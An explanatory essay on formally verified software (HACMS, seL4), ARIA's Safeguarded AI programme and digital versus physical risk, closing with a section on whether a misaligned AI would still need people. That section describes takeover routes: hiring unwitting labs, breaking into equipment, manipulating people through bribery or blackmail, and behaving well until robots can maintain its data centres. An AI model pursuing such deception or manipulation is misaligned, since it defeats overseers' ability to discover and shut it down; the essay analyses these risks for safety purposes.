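A US military project shows how much a software proof can achieve without a model of the physical world. In 2013, testers hired by the research agency DARPA broke into the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the testers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

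In February 2017, a helicopter with rebuilt software flew near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack took over some subsystems but couldn't affect the helicopter's safe operation. The safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

The new software ran on seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system kernel) that keeps other programs apart and lets them communicate only through permitted channels. The developers of seL4 proved that its C code meets its specification and that no program can change data without permission. The project's quadcopter had the same overall design as the helicopter, and on it the engineers confined the camera software to its own compartment. The camera software could reach the flight computer only through a small trusted program that passed on commands from the ground if they were authentic.

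This kind of isolation is a discrete property, because a program either has permission to write to a piece of memory or doesn't. The engineers could therefore prove it without a model of wind or rotor blades.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the same project, HACMS, secured the quadcopter. Before the changes, testers had taken control of it in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The engineers then proved that the new version ignores every malformed or inauthentic message, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller and takes effect. The testers failed to break into the new version by radio, although they had six weeks and the complete source code.

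The project deliberately limited what it tried to establish. Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains uncertain about the kernel itself. The table combines these limits with those of the quadcopter proofs.

| Subject | What the proofs establish | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
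| The kernel's code | The C code meets its specification | About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code |
| Separation of programs | No program can change data without permission | Faulty chips, and devices that write directly to memory |
| Secrecy | No leaks through the kernel's stored data | Leaks through timing, such as how long an operation takes |
| Radio commands | The quadcopter ignores invalid messages and eventually acts on valid ones | Jamming, and whether it acts in time |
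| Flight | Nothing | Wind, engine failure and hills |

The proofs are still useful despite these gaps because, as the seL4 project points out, people can examine a short list of assumptions much more easily than many thousands of lines of code. But some assumptions always remain. A cosmic ray can change a value in memory, for example, and even with a mathematical proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". The project also notes that some of its proofs apply only to certain processors and configurations.

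HACMS therefore supports both sides of the debate. On a real aircraft with a person on board, its formally verified software blocked attacks that had previously worked. But the proofs succeeded by leaving out most of what the critics consider impossible to model.

### How ARIA changed its programme

The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led before Ammann took over. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks its proposals.

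In November 2025, ARIA stopped a planned competition to develop specialised AI models for the programme. It moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so it would probably gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

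ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes. Ammann's programme is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Its existing projects on physical systems were to continue until their scheduled end.

Ammann explains that by May 2026, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA once thought that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, but it now considers that hope mistaken. Secure software can protect a power station whichever model an attacker uses, including a powerful open model run without a gatekeeper.

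Dalrymple gave two further reasons for starting with software. Researchers get results sooner there, and the need is urgent because power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires. One early idea was a formally verified firewall to protect these connections.

These reasons don't include failed attempts to verify continuous systems. ARIA cancelled the funding round before the projects that might have tested this could begin, so the change isn't evidence about whether such systems can be verified. The May 2026 plan still includes energy, transport and medical devices as later aims, and the programme's theorists are looking for a common way to model systems with discrete and continuous parts. Ammann accepts that it may be impossible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and the programme hopes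 that AI can find certificates for such systems instead.

### Fast attacks and slow machinery

ARIA's emphasis on cybersecurity fits the view that digital attacks are the more immediate danger. Fisher and colleagues similarly chose to defend against remote attacks, because a remote attacker can strike many machines at once over a wide area, while a physical attack on the same scale takes far more resources.

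Cars show the difference between digital and physical harm. In 2011, researchers replaced all the software in a car without touching it. One method used a song on a CD that played normally on a PC but ran the researchers' code on the car's CD player. In 2015, two hackers remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep while a reporter was driving it on a highway, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Sabotaging that many vehicles by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 27 years of nonstop work.

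AI makes digital attacks even easier to carry out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 used familiar methods but were faster and more persistent. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defenders can benefit from easy copying too, because a company can send the same fix to every machine it has sold.

The opposing view gives more weight to physical harm because people often can't undo it. An operator can halt a program and restore a database from a backup, but deaths in an epidemic are permanent. Physical attacks are usually slower, though, which gives people time to intervene. The terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario need a laboratory and a fleet of drones, and someone could become suspicious of either.

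Digital harm can also be irreversible, because nobody can take back a file once strangers have copied it. Tegmark and Omohundro note that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights leaked within a week.

A digital attack can also have physical effects, as it did with the Jeep. In 2011, a security researcher showed that an attacker could wirelessly make an insulin pump deliver the wrong dose. Such attacks can happen at the speed of software and may do permanent damage. Digital attacks therefore become more dangerous as people connect more machines to networks. Dalrymple and colleagues think weak cybersecurity in critical infrastructure may be one of the largest sources of catastrophic risk today.

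### Would a misaligned system still need people?

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users don't want. It runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and for now people provide all three. The best general-purpose household robots still fail at many chores, so they couldn't take over this work. If an AI system incapacitated humanity in 2026, the data centres it runs on would eventually stop working.

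Physical plans are also hard to get right. An AI system would face the same modelling problems in creating a new virus as a verifier would in ruling one out. The system would probably need experiments, which take time and materials and which people might notice. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use this dependence on physical resources by guarding biological laboratories, the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

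Others doubt that needing machinery limits a system much, because it doesn't have to own the machines it uses. It could hire a laboratory that doesn't know the purpose of the work, or break into online equipment. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. On this view, a misaligned system could get physical work done long before robots were good enough to do it.

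Also, the need for electricity restrains an AI system only if it plans to keep running. A system that pursued a short-term goal might damage a power grid without considering its own supply. A human attacker who uses AI doesn't depend on the AI's survival.

The two answers are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Dependence on machinery is probably a real obstacle to a permanent takeover today, because it makes it hard for an AI system to do without people. It is probably a much weaker obstacle to a catastrophic attack, since it doesn't prevent the system from harming a great many people.

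How long the obstacle lasts depends on progress in robotics, and forecasts of that progress differ by decades. A misaligned system might also behave well until robots could maintain its data centres. People could still shut it down in the meantime, but only if they discovered its intentions, which is becoming harder as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.
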